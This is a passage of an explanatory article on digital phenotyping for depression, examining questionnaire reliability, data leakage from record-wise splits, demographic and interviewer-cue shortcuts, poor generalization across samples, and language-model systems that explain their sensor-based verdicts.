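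Individual items agree less well than totals, because errors in single answers partly cancel out when the answers are added up. Vague questions also lower agreement. One PHQ-8 item asks whether people have been moving or speaking slowly "or the opposite", so a high score could mean that someone is sluggish or that they can't sit still. It would be hard to train a phone-based algorithm to detect both from the same label. Douglas and colleagues added follow-up questions to separate the meanings of several items. For appetite, this small change raised the correlation with the interviewer's rating from 0.41 to 0.61.

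The labels also change over time. Among people who started with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, 89.1 percent later scored below 10 at least once after a drop of five points or more. With about 26 questionnaires per person, random error would produce some of these drops, and people may be more likely to join a study when they feel at their worst. Still, if the intake label were applied to a whole year of sensor data, a model would be trained on many weeks in which the label was wrong.

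Douglas and colleagues report the study's design and questionnaire data, but not how well the sensors performed. They say the analyses are still under way. A follow-up with 699 people across the United States has finished collecting data. UCLA Depression Grand Challenge's *National Digital Mental Health Study completes data collection* says the next step is to compare the sensor data with self-reported symptoms.

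OPTIMA, a separate UCLA study of people with depression and a reduced capacity for pleasure, has produced some sensor results. Akre (2024), in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Depression Symptoms with Smartphones and Consumer Wearable Devices*, concluded that self-reported and device-measured sleep quality were different constructs and gave different information about depression. Unusual patterns in the sensor data had no significant relationship with changes in depression. Models detected people's momentary mood and enjoyment better than chance, but their performance varied between demographic and clinical groups. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* used 245 of the 342 OPTIMA participants, leaving out people with too little data or who always gave the same answers, so its results may not apply to patients who rarely wear the watch.

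### How noise shrinks a correlation

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them, as it did for the smartwatch stress score. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

*Passive Sensing of Prediction of Moment-To-Moment Depressed Mood among Undergraduates* gives a correlation of 0.71 between scores on a 14-item depression scale completed two weeks apart. If that is the questionnaire's reliability and a phone feature has a reliability of 0.60, measurement error would multiply the true correlation between them by 0.65, the square root of 0.71 × 0.60. A true correlation of 0.40 would then appear as 0.26, and a perfect one as 0.65.

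The calculation also works in reverse. The pooled correlation between distance travelled and depressive symptoms was −0.25. With the same reliabilities, the true correlation would be about −0.38. The shared variance would rise from 6 to 15 percent, but distance would still leave most of the variation in depression unexplained.

The correction is easy to abuse. If someone assumed that the phone feature had a reliability of only 0.20, the same −0.25 would become −0.66, so a worse sensor would appear to have a stronger link with depression. Researchers should therefore measure reliability in their own sample. They also have to decide what counts as error, because some people's depression really changes in two weeks and a test-retest correlation treats that change as noise. The correction can't remove systematic errors. If a broken leg affects both the questionnaire score and the phone feature,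 its effect will remain in the corrected correlation.

Noise is a bigger problem for clinics that monitor change. If a score has the same spread on both occasions, the reliability of the difference between them is:

reliability of change = (reliability of score − correlation between occasions) / (1 − correlation between occasions)

Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, which is good, and people's scores on two occasions correlate 0.70. The reliability of the change in scores is then (0.85 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 0.50. Half of the variance in the changes that a phone is supposed to track would be random error. This may be one reason why within-person correlations are so small, although it can't explain why some features correlate less than others with the same questionnaire.

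### Depression or stress?

Overlap between questionnaires also makes it hard to tell what a sensor index measures. Suppose an index correlates 0.30 with depression, and is related to perceived stress only because depression and stress correlate 0.84 with each other. Its correlation with stress would be 0.30 × 0.84, or 0.25. Likewise, an index that measured stress and correlated 0.30 with it would correlate 0.25 with depression. If a paper reports only that its index correlates about 0.3 with the PHQ-9, readers cannot tell whether the index measures depression or stress.

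Reporting both correlations would help, but small samples can't reliably distinguish a gap between 0.30 and 0.25 from chance variation. A study would need about 1,000 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 52 participants, the median in the review of smartphone studies by Dumas and colleagues, chance could easily shift the difference by 0.15 in either direction. The Digital Mental Health Study is large enough, but a gap this small could arise partly because one questionnaire is more reliable than the other.

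It is still possible to distinguish depression from stress. When an index correlates 0.30 with depression, and depression correlates 0.84 with stress, the index's correlation with stress can be anything from −0.27 to 0.77. A correlation of 0.05 would be strong evidence that the index detects something specific to depression. Any team that has given its participants both questionnaires can check this without collecting more data.

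Single symptoms allow a sharper comparison than total scores. In the Digital Mental Health Study, pairs of items about the same symptom had a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.34 for pairs about different symptoms. The two ranges overlapped, but the gap between the medians is much wider than the gap between 0.30 and 0.25. A typing-speed measure that correlated with slowed movement but not with worry or guilt would be easier to interpret than one that correlated with all three.

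### Should sensors replace the categories?

If the diagnoses are this messy, perhaps sensors shouldn't have to agree with them. Galatzer-Levy and Onnela trace the mess to a practical decision to treat symptoms in the DSM criteria as interchangeable and equally important, which gave clinicians simple rules they could score by hand. Computers don't need rules this simple. The two-week requirement for depression is also too long to capture the effects of drugs such as ketamine, which may change symptoms within minutes or hours. Sensors could follow behaviour on that timescale, and machine learning could find patterns that no checklist contains.

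The idea of replacing diagnostic categories is older than most digital phenotyping. The US National Institute of Mental Health started the Research Domain Criteria while Insel was its director. The programme encourages scientists to study the brain and behaviour along dimensions such as responses to threat and reward, instead of comparing people with and without a DSM diagnosis. Insel and others hoped that phones would supply the behavioural data such a system needs.

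The argument about speed holds for the questionnaires, but it doesn't establish the need for sensors, because a patient on ketamine can answer a question about mood every hour. To show that a sensor adds something, researchers would have to find a change that it detects but that doesn't appear in the patient's answers.

A model trained on questionnaire scores or diagnoses inherits some of their faults, as sceptics argue, but not all of them. If PHQ-9 scores are randomly too high for some people and too low for others, the errors largely cancel out over thousands of training examples, and the model can end up closer to the truth than any single questionnaire score. The model will also look less accurate than it is when tested against the questionnaire, because the questionnaire's own errors lower the correlation. Predictions that correlated 0.80 with people's true level of depression would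 correlate only about 0.67 with a questionnaire whose reliability was 0.71.

More training data won't correct systematic errors in a questionnaire, because the model will only learn to reproduce them more precisely. If the PHQ-9 gives points to every parent of a newborn for broken sleep and fatigue, the model will learn to treat the movements of new parents as a sign of depression. It also can't learn much about symptoms that the questionnaire leaves out, such as irritability, unless they happen to accompany the symptoms it includes.

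The alternative is to ignore the labels and let an algorithm group people by their sensor data. But most clustering algorithms can produce groups from almost any data, and those groups may have no medical meaning. For example, they may separate drivers from cyclists, or nurses from accountants. Galatzer-Levy and Onnela recount how Emil Kraepelin, the German psychiatrist who laid the foundations of modern diagnosis, noticed that behaviours such as agitation and lethargy can occur in anyone and have many causes, including alcohol and lack of sleep. He thought they became meaningful only when they clustered together and persisted. This is a good reason to record behaviour over months, but it also means that a week of unusual phone data is not enough to identify a symptom.

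In practice, few projects abandon the old labels entirely. Lampe, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Interindividual differences in digital phenotypes of major depressive disorder*, aimed to describe how sensor patterns vary among people with depression, which is sensible given how varied the diagnosis is. But they chose participants by that diagnosis and built the study on five "previously established digital biomarkers of depression", such as low activity and disturbed sleep. Researchers generally establish such markers by comparing them with diagnoses and questionnaires, so the old labels still influence what the study looks for.

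In *Digital Phenotyping: Data-Driven Psychiatry to Redefine Mental Health*, Oudin, Maatoug and colleagues (2023) point out that a dimensional system still needs thresholds for treatment, ignores how one dimension may cause another, and may include dimensions unrelated to whether a person can function. They also criticise categories, because arbitrary cutoffs leave some people who seek help without care. Galatzer-Levy and Onnela acknowledge that the Research Domain Criteria never specified how scientists should combine the data it called for.

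Critics of the DSM are right that its categories are a poor target, but this is not evidence for any particular replacement. Like the thermometer in Cronbach and Meehl's account, a new digital category would need a theory to explain it and better predictions than the measure it replaced. Fried's proposal to study individual symptoms is less ambitious and easier to test. It still covers the experiences that bring patients to a doctor, but doesn't assume that their sum measures one disease.

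### Are sensor data objective?

Supporters of digital phenotyping often describe its data as objective. Carmi, Abbas and colleagues write in *Identification, Prediction, and Intervention Via Remote Digital Technology* that digital assessment leads to objective measurements, "removing clinician and patient bias from the assessment". A step count is objective in the sense that it doesn't depend on what the wearer remembers or wants to admit. A patient may tell his doctor that he goes for a walk every day, but this doesn't change the number of steps his watch recorded.

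People's choices affect the data long before anyone sees a score. The patient decides whether to wear the watch. In the Digital Mental Health Study, only 61.6 percent of people with severe symptoms at screening completed the year, compared with 79.9 percent of those with few or no symptoms, so the sickest people contributed less data. Researchers then choose how to calculate each feature, unless a company has already chosen for them. In the same study, Apple's software processed location and sound on the device and passed on only the finished features, including estimates of the emotion in a person's voice. A mood inferred from a voice is an interpretation, even if the software produces the same result every time.

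Using self-reports as training labels brings back the subjectivity that sensors were supposed to remove. If a model learns to predict PHQ-9 scores from steps and heart rate, its output is an estimate of how the patient would have answered the questionnaire. That estimate can be useful, but it is no more objective than the answers used to train the model.

Some symptoms are feelings, and the patient's account of them isn't a bias to remove. If a woman says she feels hopeless, her doctor should believe her, even if her phone shows that she went to work, met friends and slept for eight hours. Insomnia is less clear-cut, because people can misjudge how long they slept. But Akre's results suggest that a watch and a sleep questionnaire measure different things, so the watch can't simply correct the questionnaire. For example, a person can sleep for seven hours and still have a problem because they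 wake up exhausted.

Slowed or restless movement is the symptom for which sensors are most likely to improve on questionnaires. The PHQ-9 asks patients whether they have been moving so slowly, or fidgeting so much, that other people could have noticed. Patients have to guess what others saw, and many guess poorly. A wrist sensor records the movement itself. To test whether it does better, researchers could film patients in several short sessions, have trained raters score their movements without knowing the diagnosis or the sensor readings, and compare both the sensor and the PHQ-9 item with those ratings. If the sensor agreed more closely with the raters, it would be the better measure of that symptom, even if it correlated only weakly with the PHQ-9 total.

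## If a model predicts a symptom score, does it measure the state?

Most projects in this field now combine dozens of features in a machine-learning model instead of correlating each feature with a questionnaire separately. Researchers start with a table in which each row, or record, covers one person over one period, such as two weeks. A record contains features, such as hours at home and number of places visited, and a label, such as whether the person scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels in one part of the table, the training data. The researchers then apply the model to the rest, the test data, and count how often its outputs match the labels. In cross-validation, they repeat both steps several times, with different test data each time.

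*Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression Severity* (Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues, 2025) describes one model that identified people with clinically significant depressive symptoms with 91 percent accuracy and another that reached 81 percent on its test data. Single features such as distance and time at home correlate with depressive symptoms at only about 0.1 to 0.25. Combining features improves prediction, but a model can also reach high accuracy by detecting something other than depression.

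### Measuring accuracy

Simple accuracy can be misleading when one group is much larger than the other. If 20 of 100 people are depressed, a model that calls everyone healthy is right 80 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Sensitivity is the share of depressed people the model correctly classifies as depressed, and specificity is the share of other people it correctly classifies as healthy. A model that classifies everyone as healthy has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 0.5, the same as guessing. With three categories, guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.33.

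For any one set of predictions, simple accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity. The model with 91 percent accuracy had a reported sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 93 percent, so the three figures can't all describe the same predictions.

Many models produce a risk score instead of a yes or no. Researchers usually judge these models by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed. Suppose three depressed people score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two people who are not depressed score 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each depressed person with each person who is not depressed gives six pairs. The depressed person scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

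### Recognising the person instead of the illness

How researchers split their data into training and test sets can determine the result. A subject-wise split keeps all of a person's records in the same set. In a record-wise split, records are assigned at random, so the model usually trains on some of a person's records and is tested on others.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with four imaginary people, two of whom have Parkinson's disease. A model diagnoses them from each person's walking speed, which is constant. It might learn a cutoff speed and predict Parkinson's for anyone slower.

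| Person | Walking speed | Diagnosis | Prediction from the other three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m/s | Healthy | Healthy |
| B | 0.6 m/s | Parkinson's | Healthy |
| C | 0.4 m/s | Healthy | Parkinson's |
| D | 0.2 m/s | Parkinson's | Parkinson's |

When trained on A, B and D, the model learns that healthy people walk faster than 0.6 m/s, so it misclassifies C. It also misclassifies B, because the data from A, C and D suggest that anyone who walks at 0.4 m/s or faster is healthy. The model classifies two of the four people correctly, which is no better than random guessing.

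Suppose each person contributes ten records and the researchers split the 40 records at random. A model that can learn more than a single cutoff will learn that every training record at exactly 0.4 m/s belongs to a healthy person. It will then classify C's remaining records, and everyone else's, with 100 percent accuracy. It would do equally well if the label were dog ownership, because each person's speed identifies them.

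The same thing happens with real data. Saeb and colleagues trained models to recognise six activities, such as walking and lying down, from the phone sensors of up to 30 people. With a subject-wise split, the error rate fell from 27 percent with two people to about 7 percent as they added more. With a record-wise split, it was about 2 percent regardless of how many people they included. They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 used record-wise splits. Among papers that reported enough detail, the median error was 5.6 percent with record-wise splits and 13 percent with subject-wise splits. Other researchers cited the two groups of papers about equally often.

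Depression studies are especially prone to this problem because symptoms often persist. Someone who is depressed in one fortnight will probably be depressed in the next, so a model that recognises the person can repeat the earlier label. Recognising people from sensor data is also fairly easy. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, tested this on 705 sets of phone and Fitbit data, each from one student in one year. A simple model trained on 50 days of data from each set matched a day's data to the correct set 46 percent of the time, compared with about 0.14 percent for guessing.

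Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a way to measure how much a model relies on recognising people. They shuffled the diagnoses at random between participants, giving all of a person's records the same new diagnosis. The shuffled labels contain no information about disease, so a model that still scores above chance with a record-wise split must be recognising individuals.

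They applied the test to phone recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's and 11 without. On the voice recordings, models trained on shuffled labels had a typical AUC of about 0.95. The model trained on the true diagnoses did no better, so its success came almost entirely from recognising the men's voices. On a finger-tapping task, models trained on shuffled labels again scored well above chance, but the model trained on the true diagnoses clearly beat them, so the tapping data did contain some information about the disease. Recognising individuals became harder with more participants, but the effect was still detectable with 240.

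In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Max Little argues that subject-wise splitting, which holds out whole people, can make a model look worse than it is because the training data may lack an important part of the pattern. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found some evidence of this in their own data, but it could not explain why models trained on shuffled labels performed so well. Little's other objection matters more for construct validity. If all the healthy participants in a study are younger than the patients, a model can diagnose new people by estimating their age, and a subject-wise split won't reveal the problem.

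### Demographic stand-ins

A model can predict depression better than chance without any information about mood, as an invented example shows. In a sample of 1,000 adults, 80 of the 800 with jobs are depressed (10%), as are 60 of the 200 without jobs (30%). A model that uses location data identifies perfectly who commutes to work and gives everyone without a job a higher risk score. None of these people were in its training data, so there is no leakage between training and test data.

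The model flags 60 of the 140 depressed people (43 percent) and 140 of the 860 others (16 percent). Its balanced accuracy and AUC are both 0.63. But its score depends only on whether a person has a job, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 among people with jobs and among people without them. The model has measured employment, but a paper that reported only the overall figures would present this as modest success at detecting depression.

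Researchers can check for this by calculating the AUC separately within each group, or by comparing the sensor model with one that uses only age, sex, income and employment. If the sensor model doesn't predict better, it adds nothing to what a clinic could learn from a short form.

### Cues from the interviewer

A model can also pick up cues from the way researchers assess people. Many teams that detect depression from speech or text use DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews in which an animated character called Ellie talks to adults from the Los Angeles area. A hidden person controls Ellie, choosing from 191 fixed prompts. Each participant's depression label comes from their PHQ-8 score.

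Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained one set of models on only the participants' words and another on only Ellie's prompts. They used 107 interviews for training and 35 for evaluation. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of people flagged as depressed who are depressed), and averaged it over the depressed and healthy groups. Their best type of model scored 0.85 with the participants' words, 0.88 with Ellie's prompts and 0.90 when they combined the two.

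With so few interviews, these differences are tiny. The scores imply that the model classified 30 of the 35 people correctly from their own words and 31 from Ellie's. The gap was larger for another type of model, which classified 26 and 30 correctly. Both types did surprisingly well from Ellie's words alone.

The model worked because Ellie's questions depended on the participants' answers. When participants said a doctor had diagnosed them with depression, Ellie tended to ask how long ago, whether they still went to therapy and, if not, why they had stopped. In one interview the researchers examined closely, the model relied on four follow-up questions. A model that read only the second half of Ellie's prompts, where most of these questions occur, scored 0.84, as good as with the whole interview. One that read only the first half scored 0.60.

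Follow-up questions about therapy are evidence of past treatment, and people who have been treated are more likely to be depressed now. But a model that relies on these questions will tend to flag people who have recovered and miss those who have never seen a doctor, who are the people a screening programme most needs to find.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two more collections in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*. In an Italian collection with 116 participants, a model that used only the interviewer's words scored 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the participants' words, even though the interviewers were told to say as little as possible. This result needs some caution because speech-recognition software produced the transcripts. In one excerpt from the other collection, the interviewer appears to say "Thanks for watching!", a phrase such software sometimes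 inserts when nobody is speaking. The "interviewer" text may therefore contain traces of the participants' pauses, which could be a real sign of depression.

They also tested the models on 47 DAIC-WOZ interviews not used to choose the settings. The best type of model fell from 0.88 to 0.62 with Ellie's prompts and from 0.85 to 0.59 with the participants' words. Choosing settings on 35 interviews had evidently inflated both earlier scores. The other type of model now scored higher with the participants' words (0.68) than with the prompts (0.53), so the shortcut of using the prompts does not always give better results on new data.

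Similar shortcuts occur elsewhere in medicine. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes an algorithm that was more likely to call a skin lesion cancerous if the photograph included a ruler, which appeared more often beside cancerous lesions. The same problem could arise in a phone study if a clinic gave patients one model of phone while healthy volunteers used their own.

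### What happens with new people

A model that has learned how depression changes behaviour should work reasonably well on people from other places and years, while one that relies on individuals' habits, local demographics or quirks of the study should fail. Testing a model on these other groups therefore helps establish what its score means as well as how useful it is, although a failure does not show which of those three things the model relied on.

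Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, applied the same procedure to 57 students on one campus and 5,262 people across the United States, all users of the mood-tracking app MindDoc. In each group, they trained new models to distinguish people with at least mild depressive symptoms from those with none.

| Features | AUC, 57 students | AUC, 5,262 US users |
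|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Demographics | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Steps | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| All combined | 0.72 | 0.60 |

In the large sample, location did slightly worse than demographics, and adding sensor data to demographics raised the AUC by only 0.01.

Chance may explain part of the gap, since an AUC based on 57 people has a margin of error of at least 0.1 either way, and the researchers tried three algorithms on four sets of features. Students on one campus also lead unusually similar lives, so differences in their movements may be more closely related to mood. But when Müller and colleagues trained separate models for more uniform groups, such as people of similar age in similar areas, the average AUC was only 0.52. The number of location records was one of the most predictive features among the students, and the more depressed students had fewer records. The model may have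 relied partly on missing data, which can have causes unrelated to movement.

Xu and colleagues provided a broader test with GLOBEM, which followed 497 students at one American university for ten weeks each year from 2018 to 2021. Some students took part in more than one year. The researchers compared how well 18 algorithms, including nine from earlier depression studies, detected at least mild symptoms. The table gives the balanced accuracy of four of these algorithms.

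| Algorithm | Same students, later weeks | Students in a year left out of training | Same students, another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of behaviours in context | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Combined models for each sensor | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Reorder, a neural network designed to generalize | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression on location and screen use | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

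The algorithm that was most accurate within a single year did no better than guessing on data from another year, while the simplest algorithm in the table lost the least accuracy. The first algorithm's advantage may have come from recognising individual students, because the within-year test trained each model on the first 80 percent of every student's data and tested it on the rest.

The last column is harder to explain by identity alone, because these models were trained on data from the same students in another year and most still performed close to chance. The pandemic is one possible reason, since daily steps fell by nearly half in 2020. Students may also have moved house, changed courses or recovered from depression. Whatever the cause, the models had not learned a sign of depression that held from one year to another, even in the same people.

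### The same behaviour in different lives

Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, studied why accuracy falls in varied samples. They trained a model to predict a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, using location, phone use and sleep data from 650 American adults. With a subject-wise split, its AUC was 0.55.

The same behaviour may indicate different levels of risk in different groups. Young people, for example, generally use their phones more than older people. If heavy phone use raises the risk score, healthy 20-year-olds may rank above depressed 60-year-olds. The model could rank people perfectly within each age group and still have an AUC of only 0.75 overall.

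The errors the researchers found followed this pattern. When they paired a healthy unemployed person with a depressed person from another employment group, the model gave the healthy person the lower score only 38 percent of the time. It scored depressed people with jobs above healthy people from other employment groups only 43 percent of the time. Among people with family incomes below $20,000, it did no better than chance at distinguishing depressed people from healthy ones.

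Müller and colleagues found no strong, systematic bias against minority groups, but they measured accuracy within each group, which can't detect errors in ranking people from different groups. Ranking errors within groups and between them would both affect a clinic with limited places. If the clinic called the 50 people with the highest scores, it could spend much of its time on healthy unemployed people while depressed employees waited.

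Giving the model each person's age and employment status might correct some of these errors. It would also make the score depend more on demographics, so two people with identical behaviour could receive different scores. That may be right if staying at home means different things in their lives, but the developers would need evidence of the difference for each group.

### More recent benchmarks

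These studies date from 2021 to 2024, and methods and tests have since improved. *NEURAI-VN Benchmark* (Pham, Ha and colleagues, 2026) used subject-wise splits throughout its analysis of phone and wearable data from 100 Vietnamese adults. Its best models distinguished depressed people from healthy ones with an F1 score of 0.71, and people with anxiety disorders from healthy ones with 0.69. Both models used participants' daily reports as well as sensor data.

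The same benchmark provides some of the discriminant evidence that most studies lack. When Pham and colleagues tested whether the models could distinguish depression from anxiety, the best score was 0.56, only slightly better than guessing. This was the highest result from 60 combinations of features and algorithms, so it may be slightly inflated. The estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on only 31 depressed and 18 anxious participants. If it is accurate, though, "probably has a mental health condition" would be a better label for the output than "depression".

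Models tend to predict better when they are adapted to the individual. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that this adaptation substantially improved forecasts of severe states. In *PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026), a language model could query the phone data of 50 cancer survivors, compare recent behaviour with each person's usual pattern and look up similar past cases. Its balanced accuracy in predicting whether someone wanted to change how they were feeling was 0.65, where chance is 0.5, and rose to 0.74 when it could also read what the person had just written in a diary.

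### Models that explain their verdicts

Language models have also changed what a prediction looks like. Instead of a bare risk score, they can produce a paragraph of reasons. Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OAK-Mind*, describe one of the most elaborate examples. Their system, also called OAK-Mind, uses GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, without training it on anyone's labelled data, and works in three steps:

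1. Four copies of the model compare a person's sleep, activity, movement and phone use in two fortnights. Each has a short summary of research on how its type of behaviour relates to depression.
2. Another copy combines the four reports and judges whether the signs of depression have eased, persisted or worsened.
3. A final copy estimates how the person would now answer two questions, about low mood and loss of interest, and concludes that they have improved, stayed the same or got worse.

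On 124 students from GLOBEM, OAK-Mind had a balanced accuracy of 0.57, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Five conventional models trained on other students scored between 0.28 and 0.46. In a second dataset of 40 students, OAK-Mind scored 0.52 and the best conventional models scored 0.44. This is an advance for a system that needs no training data, though both samples are small and include only students.

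It is less clear how much of the accuracy comes from the sensors. OAK-Mind also receives the person's answers to the two questions at the start, which add up to a score from 0 to 6. Someone who starts at 0 can't improve, and someone who starts at 6 can't get worse. Because of random error, high scores also tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. A simple rule based on the first score could therefore beat guessing without any sensor data. The conventional models received the same starting score, so the comparison was fair, but Ji and colleagues did not test any method that used the score without the sensors. They could test what the sensors contribute by giving OAK-Mind each student's own starting score with another student's sensor data and measuring how much the accuracy falls.

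A model's explanation can sound reasonable even when its verdict is wrong. Ji and colleagues describe a student whose score was 0 both times. OAK-Mind reported worse sleep, some improvement in activity and movement, and irregular phone use, and correctly classified the student's depression as unchanged. A version with one copy of the model in place of the four specialists reported much the same changes but classified the student as worse, on the grounds that the daytime improvements "do not outweigh the sleep deterioration". Either account would sound reasonable to a clinician who saw only that one, so a reasonable-sounding account is little evidence that the verdict is right.

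The research summaries also had less influence than the explanations might suggest. When Ji and colleagues removed them, balanced accuracy on this task fell only from 0.57 to 0.54, and one of the two F1 measures rose slightly. The summaries describe average tendencies, such as depressed people going out less, and most measures of movement are only weakly associated with depression. An explanation that applies such a tendency to one student can make it sound like the cause of that student's symptoms.

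An accurate explanation of how the model reached its answer could provide evidence about the process behind a score, one of Messick's six aspects of validity. Ji and colleagues did not test whether their explanations were accurate or faithful, and say this needs further work. One test would be to replace data showing that a student slept poorly with normal sleep data. If the explanation correctly gave poor sleep as a reason for the model's answer, the answer should change.

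Until someone makes such checks, an explanation mainly makes the label more persuasive, though it can still be useful as something to check with the patient. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a system correctly reports that a person is moving less, and the person could then explain that an injury is the cause. A risk score alone would give the patient nothing to correct. The patient's answer, rather than the explanation itself, adds evidence about what the score means.

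Some systems that analyse "smartphone data" depend on people's own words. *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, 2026) reported that language models could predict depressed moods in teenagers within days. The study's leader, Isaac Treves, says the AI analyses "smartphone text entries". If a girl writes that she dreads the week ahead and the model predicts a low mood, it has interpreted a self-report. That could be a good way to offer timely help, as the team intends, but it does not show that passive sensing can detect depression.

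*Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy* tested a language model's output more directly. The model read text entries by adolescents with a reduced capacity for pleasure and rated how active and engaged the writers were. Its ratings agreed with an established questionnaire. They were also higher when the adolescents visited more places and spent less time at home, but were unrelated to how far from home they went. Agreement between the model's ratings, the questionnaire and the movement data is convergent evidence, and it would count even if the model had given no reasons for its ratings.

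### When prediction is enough

One reply is that a phone score, like the employer's block-building test, doesn't need to measure the state it is named after if its predictions are good. Suppose a clinic wants to decide which patients should get their next questionnaire early. It only needs to know who is likely to score highly, and it will soon find any mistakes when the patients fill in the questionnaire. If the model's predictions are also accurate for new patients at the same clinic, it matters little whether the predictions depend on mood, employment or gaps in the data.

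Recognising the patient is also legitimate when the task is to forecast the future of someone the clinic already knows. Saeb and colleagues and Gaël Varoquaux, who disagreed with Little on other points, accept that a personal model can learn from a patient's past as long as it is tested only on later data. But such a model has to predict better than the patient's history alone. Suppose 10 of 100 patients relapse in a given month. Predicting that no one will change is right for 90 of them but misses every relapse. A model that had mainly learned each patient's usual level could be similarly accurate and just as useless for detecting relapse. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* acknowledges that participant identity in its models captures differences between people, possibly including gender.

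Predictive accuracy is therefore enough to justify a narrow range of uses, where the outcome matters in itself, conditions stay the same and someone keeps checking the results. It doesn't justify using the model in a new population without testing it again. It also doesn't justify a company telling a user "you are depressed", because that is a claim about the person's state, not about a future questionnaire score.

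A model that accurately predicted questionnaire scores in every earlier sample could still mislead researchers in a treatment trial. Suppose it predicts depression partly from low step counts, and researchers use its score to test a drug that makes people restless. The patients pace, their step counts rise, and the model's depression scores fall. The researchers would conclude that the drug relieves depression when it has only made people walk more.

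## When does a signal mean enough to act on?

A clinician who receives an accurate prediction still has to decide whether to phone the patient, change a prescription or do nothing. The right choice often depends on facts about the patient's life and treatment that the sensors did not record.

For *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care*, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues (2026) interviewed 102 people about the benefits and risks of bringing "computer perception" into care. This is their term for digital phenotyping and related methods, such as software that infers emotion from faces. Participants watched a 90-second video about the technology before the interview, which lasted about 45 minutes. The table gives the number of people in each group who raised each kind of concern at least once.

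| Concern | Adolescents (20) | Caregivers (20) | Clinicians (20) | Developers (21) | Scholars (21) | All (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 16 | 20 | 17 | 16 | 19 | 88 |
| Trustworthiness of the technology | 8 | 15 | 15 | 17 | 17 | 72 |
| Harm to patients | 4 | 18 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 65 |
| Usefulness and implementation | 4 | 9 | 15 | 15 | 17 | 60 |
| Relevance to the particular patient | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 24 |
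| Regulation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| Philosophical objections | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 13 |

The study's central claim comes from respondents, who warned that "decontextualized" metrics "lack the construct validity required for clinical actionability", because the software infers a state without information about what the behaviour means to the person. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues present this warning as running through all the interviews, but only 24 people, including three of the 20 clinicians, raised the theme it mainly belongs to. The counts are a poor guide to how much people care, though. Most people mentioned privacy, for example, but the interviewers had asked about it directly.

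Interviews like these can show which mistakes people expect and what they would want to know before acting on a score. They can't show how often the software makes those mistakes, because nobody compared its output with a patient's actual state. The sample also limits what the study can show about relapse. The adolescents were aged 12 to 17, nine of them had no diagnosis or symptoms, and the others had conditions such as autism, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Many of the systems that alert clinics, however, are meant for adults with bipolar disorder or psychosis.

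### One signal, four explanations

Suppose a 22-year-old student with bipolar disorder lets her clinic monitor her phone. For a week it records half her usual movement and a third of her usual messages. She may be entering a depressive episode, or she may be revising for exams, using a borrowed phone because hers is broken, or reading on a beach.

| Explanation | What the clinician needs to know | Could more sensors help? | Could her own baseline help? | Could a brief question help? |
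|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse | Her mood, interest in things and sleep | Partly: a change in sleep would fit but not prove it | Partly: it shows the week is unusual for her | Usually, if she answers and recognises the signs |
| Exam week | Her exam dates, and whether she is otherwise well | Yes, with access to her calendar | Only if it includes earlier exams | Yes |
| Broken phone | When the fault began | Yes: fault logs, or a watch that still counts steps | No: the drop looks more alarming | Only if it reaches her some other way |
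| Holiday | Where she is, and whether she planned the trip | Yes: her location is far from home | Only if it includes earlier holidays | Yes |

A brief question works best overall, but it can fail. The explanations can also overlap: exams might bring on a relapse, in which case "it's just exams" could be true but incomplete.

*Ethical Dimensions of Digital Phenotyping Within the Context of Mental Healthcare* (D'Alfonso, Coghlan and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of reasoning abductive inference, which means choosing the best of several possible explanations. In one example, a client who normally puts the phone down by midnight starts using it in the small hours. This suggests insomnia, unless the client is a soccer fan following a tournament in another time zone. In another, a client stops charging their phone, which might indicate low motivation, but calendar and location data showing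 a packed week would make that explanation less likely. Extra data can therefore help rule out an explanation even when they can't confirm one.

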